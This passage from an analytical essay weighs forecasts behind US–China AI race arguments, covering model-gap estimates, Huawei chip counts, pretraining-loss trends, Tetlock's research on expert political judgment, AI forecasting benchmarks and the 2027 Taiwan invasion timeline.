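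On Epoch's index, the gap has stayed under two years since 2023. Lee, Allison and Schmidt expected China to advance sooner than it did, while writers in 2023 and 2024 were too pessimistic about its progress. Both groups mostly extrapolated from what was visible at the time, either China's enormous internet companies or the shock of ChatGPT.

### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek's R1 was the first clear test of the forecast that chip controls would keep China years behind, and the forecast failed. R1 was weaker evidence against the controls themselves. Early reports gave a training budget of $6 million, but later analysis put DeepSeek's real costs nearer $1.6 billion, and the company had bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) says that American models of the same period probably performed better for their price. Cloutier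 and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). In the broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Axios wrote that the American lead was gone. But of the 35 tests Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. So even on tests that Moonshot chose, K3 matched the best American models only if Fable 5 is excluded.

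By the end of November the headlines had reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A week later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had taken 93 days to match an American closed model. Moonshot's model still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

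The table lists the estimates published in 2026. The Bloomberg Intelligence figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the October figure from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and the Mozilla figure from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
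|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March | best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May | best American and Chinese models | about 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | closed and open-weight models | 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | best American and Chinese models | 6% (9% in May) |
| Mozilla | 2026 | American frontier and Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| China Daily | October | best American and Chinese models | about 3% |
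| EconoTimes | December | best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points |

A gap of four to eight months fits most of this evidence. CAISI's estimate uses the most careful method, but it predates Kimi K3, and no one has published a comparable estimate of the national gap since. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, and American companies that want stricter export controls have their own interest in how the gap is described, so neither side's headline figure deserves much weight without the method behind it.

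### "Why America Wins"

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Chinese models in the scenario lag American ones by three to six months through 2028. When readers objected that this underestimated China, the group replied in *Why America Wins* that compute is the deciding factor.

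The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. A six-month lead is consistent with this fivefold advantage because American chips are spread across several rival companies. The group assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026 and put 10 percent of the world total into one national project, while the leading American company held 15 to 20 percent. The American leader would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its rival, a gap equal to five to nine months of growth at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Epoch measures.

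| Forecast or assumption, 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US keeps about 75% of AI compute | 72% since 2022 |
| China keeps about 15% | about 10% since 2022 |
| China starts pooling its compute in 2026 | its best models still come from competing companies |
| Chinese models lag by 3 to 6 months | 4 to 8 months on most measures |
| China cannot replace foreign chips before the early 2030s | not yet testable |

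The group forecast the shares well, although Epoch counts where chips have landed since 2022 and the group may have counted differently. Its forecast of China's share missed, as its own figures suggested it would. The group thought that Chinese companies were spending a quarter as much on chips as American ones and paying about 60 percent more for the same compute. They would then be buying only about a sixth as much compute, so China's share of the total was more likely to shrink than to hold steady.

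The forecast of the lag was nearly right, but China had less compute than the group expected and did not pool it. Chinese labs must therefore have narrowed the gap in other ways, which weakens the claim that compute determines nearly everything.

The group's argument about researchers has a similar weakness. It allowed that China might have two to four times as much talent, but dismissed this because, in its model, even a thousandfold increase in top researchers would speed up AI progress only 25 times. But if each doubling of researchers within that range multiplies speed by the same factor, twice the talent makes progress about 1.4 times as fast and four times the talent makes it about 1.9 times as fast, which are large effects over several years. The group's better reply was that the United States draws talent from the whole world, but that advantage is shrinking. The Next Web, citing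 the AI Index, reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 percent.

The forecast about Chinese chipmaking extends further into the future. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the world's best chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China, so SMIC, China's main chipmaker, makes worse chips at lower yields. The group expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls stayed mediocre, and in the late 2030s if Washington enforced them well and extended them to equipment and components. It said China would be in a strong position if the explosion in AI progress came in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. As one reader pointed out,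 the forecast didn't include an invasion of Taiwan, which would change every number in it.

### Counting Huawei's chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, but doesn't publish how many it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. The research company SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's 2025 shipments of all Ascend chips at about 800,000.

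These numbers differ partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so an analyst who counts dies gets twice the figure of one who counts finished chips. Huawei also had a stock of dies that TSMC made before the United States cut off the supply. A forecaster who mistakes that stock for new production will overestimate output in later years. Chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which China has trouble making.

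Everyone involved has something to gain from a particular number, as the American armed services did in the 1950s. A low estimate of Huawei's output makes export controls look successful, though Kessler warned Congress not to take much comfort from his figure. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, benefits when officials believe that Huawei can meet Chinese demand anyway. These disputes matter less for the projection that Anthropic cites, which compares Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's. It puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and tripling that would bring it to only 12 percent.

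### Forecasters were too slow on AI itself

The race argument also depends on when powerful AI will arrive, and forecasters have a track record on that question too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) and 80 subject experts made, debated and revised forecasts. The Institute scored the short-range questions in 2025.

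Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

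Forecasts of Soviet bombers, Chinese births and Chinese growth were mostly too high, while the tournament's forecasts of AI progress were too low. These errors give some support to people who, like Aschenbrenner, expected powerful AI early. They don't show who will have it first, because the questions were about the best AI anywhere, and the forecasters could have been just as wrong if China had led.

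### The acceleration in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a new kind of evidence in November 2026. Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about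 17 percent a year after it.

How much faster AI is improving is a separate question. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and finished tasks. That stage can greatly affect what a model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models improved a great deal. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison, and the sample of code was small.

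gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a plainer explanation of the sudden drop. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is one company catching up with its own earlier trend, and it will slow down. METR also has evidence that points to a smaller acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the change, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 December METR researchers acknowledged that two capability indexes, including Epoch's, don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. They suggested that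 models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A doubling of speed is therefore better supported than a sevenfold increase. The loss figures also come from one American company, so they don't measure the AI gap.

### Why the same gap in months can mean more

The gap in ability is the gap in months multiplied by the speed of progress. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year.

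| Speed of the leader | What an 8-month gap is worth |
|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 4 points |
| 14 points a year | 9 points |
| 28 points a year (a further doubling) | 19 points |

Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An eight-month gap between countries equaled half that difference at the old rate of progress. It equals a little more than the full difference at the current rate of 14 points a year, and would equal more than twice the difference if the rate doubled again. The measured gap could therefore stay at eight months every year while the difference in capability grew.

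The gap measured in months also grows slowly when only the leader speeds up. Suppose America's best model gains 14 points a year and China's trails by eight months, or 9.3 points. America then doubles its pace while China's stays the same. A year later China is 23.3 points behind, two and a half times the original gap. But America's best model passed China's new level only ten months earlier, so the gap in months has grown by only a quarter, from eight to ten.

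Months are still the better unit for measuring the gap when it affects work that people do at their own pace. A software company takes about as long to get a security fix to its users whether AI is improving by 6 points a year or 28. It needs to know whether a model that anyone can download is capable enough to carry out an attack, however far ahead the best American model is. Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.3 has already shown that it is in one controlled test by Epoch, where it broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

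## Expert predictions about world politics

AI race arguments also depend on what people in power will do. An advocate has to judge whether China's leaders would use a lead in AI against the United States, and the peaking-power thesis depends on whether those leaders believe their country's position will weaken. Governments can't settle such questions with chip counts and birth rates, so they ask experts. Psychologists have graded experts' political forecasts since the 1980s, usually with the Brier score.

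### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scorers average it over many forecasts, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives a coup a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the coup happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

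Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). One who says 50 percent can expect 0.25, and one who says the event is certain to happen can expect 0.30.

A low error score doesn't prove skill, because some questions are easy. Anyone who predicts every year that Iceland won't build an atomic bomb will have a nearly perfect record. Researchers therefore compare forecasters' scores with the score of a simple rule applied to the same questions.

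### Tetlock's 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years on the best-known study of this kind and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They forecast by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, gives another example, in which the outcomes were GDP growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. Most of the forecasts Tetlock scored looked one to five years ahead.

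Philip Tetlock compared the experts with several simple rules. One gave all three possible outcomes the same chance, another used the base rate of each outcome, and a third assumed that recent trends would continue. The experts did a little better than the first rule and had trouble beating the other two. Statistical models that extrapolated each country's recent figures did clearly better than the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than experts from other fields.

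Overconfidence explains part of the experts' poor scores. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events the experts called 90 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such forecasts would have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, the same as always saying 50 percent. An expert with the same knowledge who said 70 percent would score 0.21, where lower is better. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on longer-range questions in their own field.

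Many reviewers took the book to mean that experts do no better than chance. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book did not show this. They add that it also did not show forecasting to be futile beyond five years, because it had no data directly on that question.

Economist Bryan Caplan's *Tackling Tetlock*, published on Bet On It, accepts that Tetlock's experts barely beat guessing but disputes what that shows about expertise. Caplan argues that Tetlock left out questions that experts would find too easy, and so would have got right. Tetlock also tried his questions on Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. Caplan's argument is a fair defence of expertise in general, but it gives less support for relying on expert judgment in the AI race debate, where experts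 dispute the important questions.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries). The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession. Both groups judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about changes to national borders, including one on China and Taiwan.

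The table combines the results for all three horizons. The second row is the score someone would get by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
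| Score from always giving the base rate | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% for events that happened | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was less than half that of the base-rate rule, while the others' error was a quarter lower than the rule's. The specialists raised half as many false alarms as the others and also missed fewer real cases, so their advantage did not come from calling every suspicious country dangerous. On borders, both groups' error was about a quarter lower than the rule's, and the specialists had no advantage. Error also grew faster with the forecast horizon on border questions. Moving from 5 years to 25 added about 0.10 to the average Brier score for borders and about 0.04 for nuclear weapons.

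The spread of nuclear weapons usually gives more warning than border changes do, because a country usually needs years of visible effort to build a bomb, including reactors or enrichment plants that outsiders can study. Borders have changed for more varied reasons, as when Russia seized Ukrainian territory and South Sudan seceded. Predicting whether China will attack Taiwan seems more like predicting border changes.

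Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points and had instructions to round down anything closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero, and a risk of 4 percent was recorded the same way as a risk of one in a million. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on how they rated those three. Sceptics can also object that Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects and that the period was calm.

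The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists averaged 11 percent and the others 18 percent. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. A good record on rare disasters mostly shows that a forecaster expected nothing to happen, and one disaster can reverse the ranking.

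Small risks also add up over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63 percent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters raised their estimates as the horizon lengthened. Most of those whose estimates started at 10 percent or more raised them too little, though the proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

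### Tournaments and intelligence analysts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 with several hundred questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its combined forecasts were 60 percent more accurate than the official control group's in the first year and 78 percent more accurate in the second. The top 2 percent of volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, mostly stayed near the top the next year, so their success was not just luck.

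The tournament produced the strongest evidence that some people forecast politics well, but only over short periods. Most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, according to a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. AI race forecasts have horizons of two years to several decades.

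Longer horizons may also reduce the superforecasters' advantage over specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament in which both groups underestimated AI progress. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate over roughly three years.

Intelligence analysts have done better than Tetlock's experts on their own kind of question. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, and Alan Barnes, a former intelligence official, collected 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50 percent more than nine times in ten, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts also tended to be underconfident, so events they called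 likely happened more often than their probabilities implied.

Mandel and Barnes could score these forecasts because Barnes's unit attached numbers to its judgments, which most intelligence agencies don't do. Analysts who know someone will check their numbers have a reason to be careful. But the analysts also chose what to forecast, and many of the questions were easy. Most concerned events no more than about a year ahead. American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, which were far too high, predicted several years ahead for programmes that analysts could barely see.

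### The "Global Trends" reports

The American government's main forecasts for 13 to 19 years ahead were the *Global Trends* reports. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, published seven of these reports between 1997 and 2021. Some statements in the reports are precise enough to check.

| Published | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | World population of 7.2 billion in 2015 | About 7.4 billion |
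| 2004 | World economy about 80% larger in 2020 than in 2000 | About 70% larger at market exchange rates, after the pandemic |
| 2008 | China has the second-largest economy by 2025 | Second-largest from 2010 |
| 2012 | China's economy passes America's a few years before 2030 | 66% of America's size in 2026 |

The reports did well on population and the world economy, which change slowly. Their forecasts for China's economy had the same problem as the banks' and consultancies' forecasts. In 2008 the Council expected China to take about 17 years to become the second-largest economy, but it took two. In 2012 the Council expected China to become the largest within 18 years, which now looks almost impossible.

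Several of the Council's warnings look impressive in hindsight. The 2008 edition described a new, highly contagious respiratory disease that might first appear in China or Southeast Asia, and mentioned coronaviruses. The 2004 edition included a fictional scenario about a new caliphate, ten years before the Islamic State declared one. The 2000 edition also warned that economic and social pressures would challenge the Chinese regime's legitimacy and perhaps its survival. The Council put no probability on any of these, so readers cannot tell whether it thought the pandemic more likely than the fall of the Chinese government. In 2012 Tetlock and the political scientist Michael Horowitz urged the Council to add numerical probabilities and track the results.

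Muehlhauser met the same problem when he tried to work out how accurate long-range forecasts usually are. He hoped to find a large collection of old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and commissioned researchers to score one such collection. Many of its forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1983 was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000, with no definition of "significant". A 1967 forecast that the United States would have 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000 was clear, but the researchers' two sources for the actual figure disagreed substantially.

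Even clear forecasts seldom came with a probability or a simple rule for comparison. Usually nobody planned to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. Muehlhauser concluded that the historical record provides little evidence about whether long-range forecasting works. This weakens the arguments of both skeptics and supporters of forecasting, who usually cite a few famous failures or successes.

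### AI systems as forecasters

AI may make careful forecasting much cheaper. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models and people questions whose answers are not yet known. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. A later update, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

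AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several have probably done so, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Of these, Cassi's system ranked highest on questions from prediction markets. It gathers information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before producing a final forecast.

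Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison on the grounds that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving, so the Institute has to estimate how people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment grew out of Tetlock's tournament team and employs superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the Institute also acknowledges the limitation. A new contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions would settle the matter.

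*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. Forecasters see the current market price before they answer the questions taken from prediction markets. By 11 August, 442 of the entrants with enough resolved questions had done worse than that price, and none had beaten it by more than luck would explain among 527 entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. A forecaster can therefore do very well on these questions by copying the market price and changing it little.

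Professional forecasters beat teams of AI bots in four other contests, held quarterly from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and their lead was statistically significant in three, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Those bots used models that are now more than a year old. The same article questions the reliability of papers that test a model on past events, because details of the outcome can leak into the model's training data or search results.

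Leakage also makes it hard to test AI systems on long horizons. A researcher can't simply ask a current model to forecast 2020 from 2005, because its training data covers 2020. The superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the comparison covers horizons of about two years at most. No one knows whether the AI systems would match Tetlock's proliferation specialists over 25 years.

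### China, Taiwan and 2027

The most influential current forecast of a rival's conduct is that China will attack Taiwan by 2027. Aschenbrenner and others cite this date alongside their dates for AGI. The forecast goes back to March 2021, when a senator on the Armed Services Committee asked Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, about the timeline for a conflict. Davidson answered that the threat to Taiwan would become manifest during the decade, "in fact, in the next six years". He cited China's growing stock of ships, aircraft and rockets, and its conduct in Hong Kong and elsewhere. He gave no probability and didn't say what would count as the threat becoming manifest.

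The second basis for the date was a statement by CIA director William Burns in February 2023. According to the German broadcaster DW, Burns said that Xi Jinping had told the army to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. An order to be ready is evidence about Chinese plans and budgets, but many people took it as a date for a war. China has never publicly confirmed the order.

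At the end of 2025, the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that, by the Pentagon's account, Chinese forces rehearsed parts of an invasion in 2024, including strikes on American forces and the blocking of ports. Observers can partly check these claims about capability against exercises and equipment.

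In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies assessed that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. The agencies also thought Chinese officials saw an invasion as extremely difficult, with a serious risk of failure. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, points out that this assessment contradicts the common reading of Burns's remark but is consistent with what he said. The Washington Times (2026) complained that the agencies had minimised the threat from China.

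By October, American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to the Reuters report *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026). They gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed the army's preparations and left the once seven-member Central Military Commission with only two active members, including Xi. China's leaders also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would bring in a friendlier government. Xi has not withdrawn the 2027 goal, but one official said that too many pieces were still missing for such a difficult operation.

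Military commanders still use 2027 as a deadline for their own forces. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific and helped prepare Davidson's testimony, said in October that 2027 was still the target for American readiness. He said it was not a prediction of when fighting might begin. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that on 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, Davidson's second successor, said he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date". But Paparo also said that China's confidence was increasing and that any declaration of readiness would be largely political.

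The people making these judgments also have interests. Davidson told the same hearing that a missile defence system for Guam was his top priority and still had no funding. In 2026 President Trump was negotiating with Xi and had held back approval of about $14 billion in arms for Taiwan, so his administration had less reason to stress the danger. These interests don't show that the judgments are wrong. The October report relied on four anonymous people, and outsiders can't see the intelligence behind it.

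If no attack comes by March 2027, that alone won't make Davidson's forecast a failure, though his critics will probably call it one. China may never have intended to attack, it may not have been ready, or American preparations may have deterred it. Davidson's warning changed what the United States did, and the Army has since been moving troops, equipment and supplies into the region, partly to make an attack less attractive. A single outcome would also be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gave the attack a 20 percent chance in 2021 will score 0.04 if it doesn't happen, whether that estimate was right or far too high.

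Even at the lower estimate for 2027, the risk adds up over later years. If the chance of an invasion were 3 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 26 percent. The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. The officials who spoke to Reuters expect China to consider force more seriously if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in 2028.

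Their account fits awkwardly with the peaking-power thesis. Leaders who expected to be weaker later would have less reason to wait for an election and finish purging their generals first. But a leader could be using a purge to prepare an army he doesn't trust, and two more years of waiting would still fall within the decade Brands and Beckley had in mind.

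## What race policies can rest on these forecasts

An unreliable forecast can still be good enough for some decisions. Each race argument depends on several forecasts, with horizons from the present to the 2040s. The table lists the main premises alongside the track record of similar forecasts.

| Argument | Premise | Horizon | Record of similar forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is rising | Its economy passes America's at market exchange rates | about 20 years | Poor: Cebr's dates alone span 32 years |
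| | It turns its size into chips and data centres | 3 to 10 years | Estimates of Huawei's current output differ fourfold |
| | It uses its strength against American interests | open-ended | Experts have struggled to beat simple rules |
| China is peaking | Its workforce shrinks | 20 years | Good: most of those workers are already alive |
| | Its growth fades | 10 years | Right about direction, weak on timing |
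| | Its leaders see a closing window and gamble | 1 to 4 years | Few forecasts that anyone can score |
| China is months behind | The AI gap has a known size | none | Estimates in 2026 ran from zero to eight months |
| | Powerful AI arrives | 1 to 3 years | Forecasters have been too slow |
| | A lead of months becomes decisive | 2 to 5 years | No past cases |

The workforce forecast is the most reliable in the table, but it has the least bearing on AI. Nobody can predict what a lab in Hangzhou will build in 2028 from the number of Chinese workers in 2045. The main strength of the argument from the AI gap is that it doesn't depend on long-range forecasts, but there is no track record for judging its last premise.

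### How doubt compounds

An argument that needs all of its premises can't be more likely than the weakest of them. Someone who is fairly confident of four independent premises, at 70 percent each, should give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 90 percent for each premise, the figure is 66 percent.

Real premises are linked, so this multiplication is only a starting point. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the race argument into four theses: (1) an AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible, (2) it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, (3) the United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost, and (4) racing to build it is America's best option even after rivals react. The third thesis implies the first, so if each is 70 percent likely, the first adds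 no further doubt, and multiplying the other three gives 34 percent.

Premises can also share a cause. Fast progress in AI, for example, makes it more likely both that advanced AI arrives early and that AI speeds up AI research. If the first premise is 70 percent likely, and each of the three later ones is 85 percent likely once the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 43 percent.

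Other links between the premises make the argument weaker than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Race arguments usually rest on the premises that Chinese labs copy American methods quickly and that a lead will be decisive, but the faster methods leak, the shorter any lead lasts. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason before answering worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. An advocate can answer that better security would stop the leaks, but that adds another premise. Depending on how the premises are linked, the chance that four premises all hold, when each is 70 percent likely, can be anything from 0 to 70 percent.

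### Opposite forecasts for the same policy

Advocates of speed cite both a rising China and a peaking one. The two forecasts can't both be true of the same decade, but a policy that suits either future is more likely to fit what happens than a policy that suits only one. If someone gives each forecast a 24 percent chance, the chance that one of them is right is 48 percent.

An advocate who would recommend the same policy whether China's economy rises or declines isn't relying much on either forecast. Such an advocate should be able to name some Chinese future in which America ought to slow down. If there isn't one, the recommendation comes from a view about AI or the Communist Party, and new figures on Chinese births or growth can't change it.

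The two forecasts also support policies on different timescales. A research programme that delivers in 2033 would come too late for the danger that Brands and Beckley describe. A steadily rising rival is a reason to make investments that take longer to produce results, such as training engineers and building power stations.

Either forecast can also support restraint. If China is rising, the United States will get better terms from an agreement now than in 2040. If China is peaking, every year of peace improves America's position, which is a reason to avoid frightening Beijing.

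### Explosive growth and ordinary GDP projections

Many advocates of racing expect AI to transform the economy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they take this possibility seriously. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

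Anyone who expects this can't also rely on a projection that China's economy will pass America's in 2045, because that projection assumes both economies will keep growing at roughly their recent rates for two decades.

Explosive growth doesn't necessarily make an early lead decisive, either. Suppose powerful AI lets an economy grow by 20 percent a year, America gets it eight months before China, and China grows at 4.5 percent a year in the meantime. By the time China gets the technology, America's economy will have gained about 10 percent relative to China's, and ordinary swings in the yuan can change their relative size by more than that. If AI doubled output every year, the gain would be about 54 percent. A lead of months would settle the balance of power only if AI raised growth far beyond anything on record or gave the leader a direct way to stop its rival, such as by disabling its weapons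 or data centres.

An advocate who is unsure about AI can still use both kinds of forecast if each applies to a different scenario. They might say that AI will probably transform growth by 2032, and that if it doesn't, China's ordinary growth is what to watch. In the second scenario, there is little reason to hurry over AI.

### Forecasts that start the race

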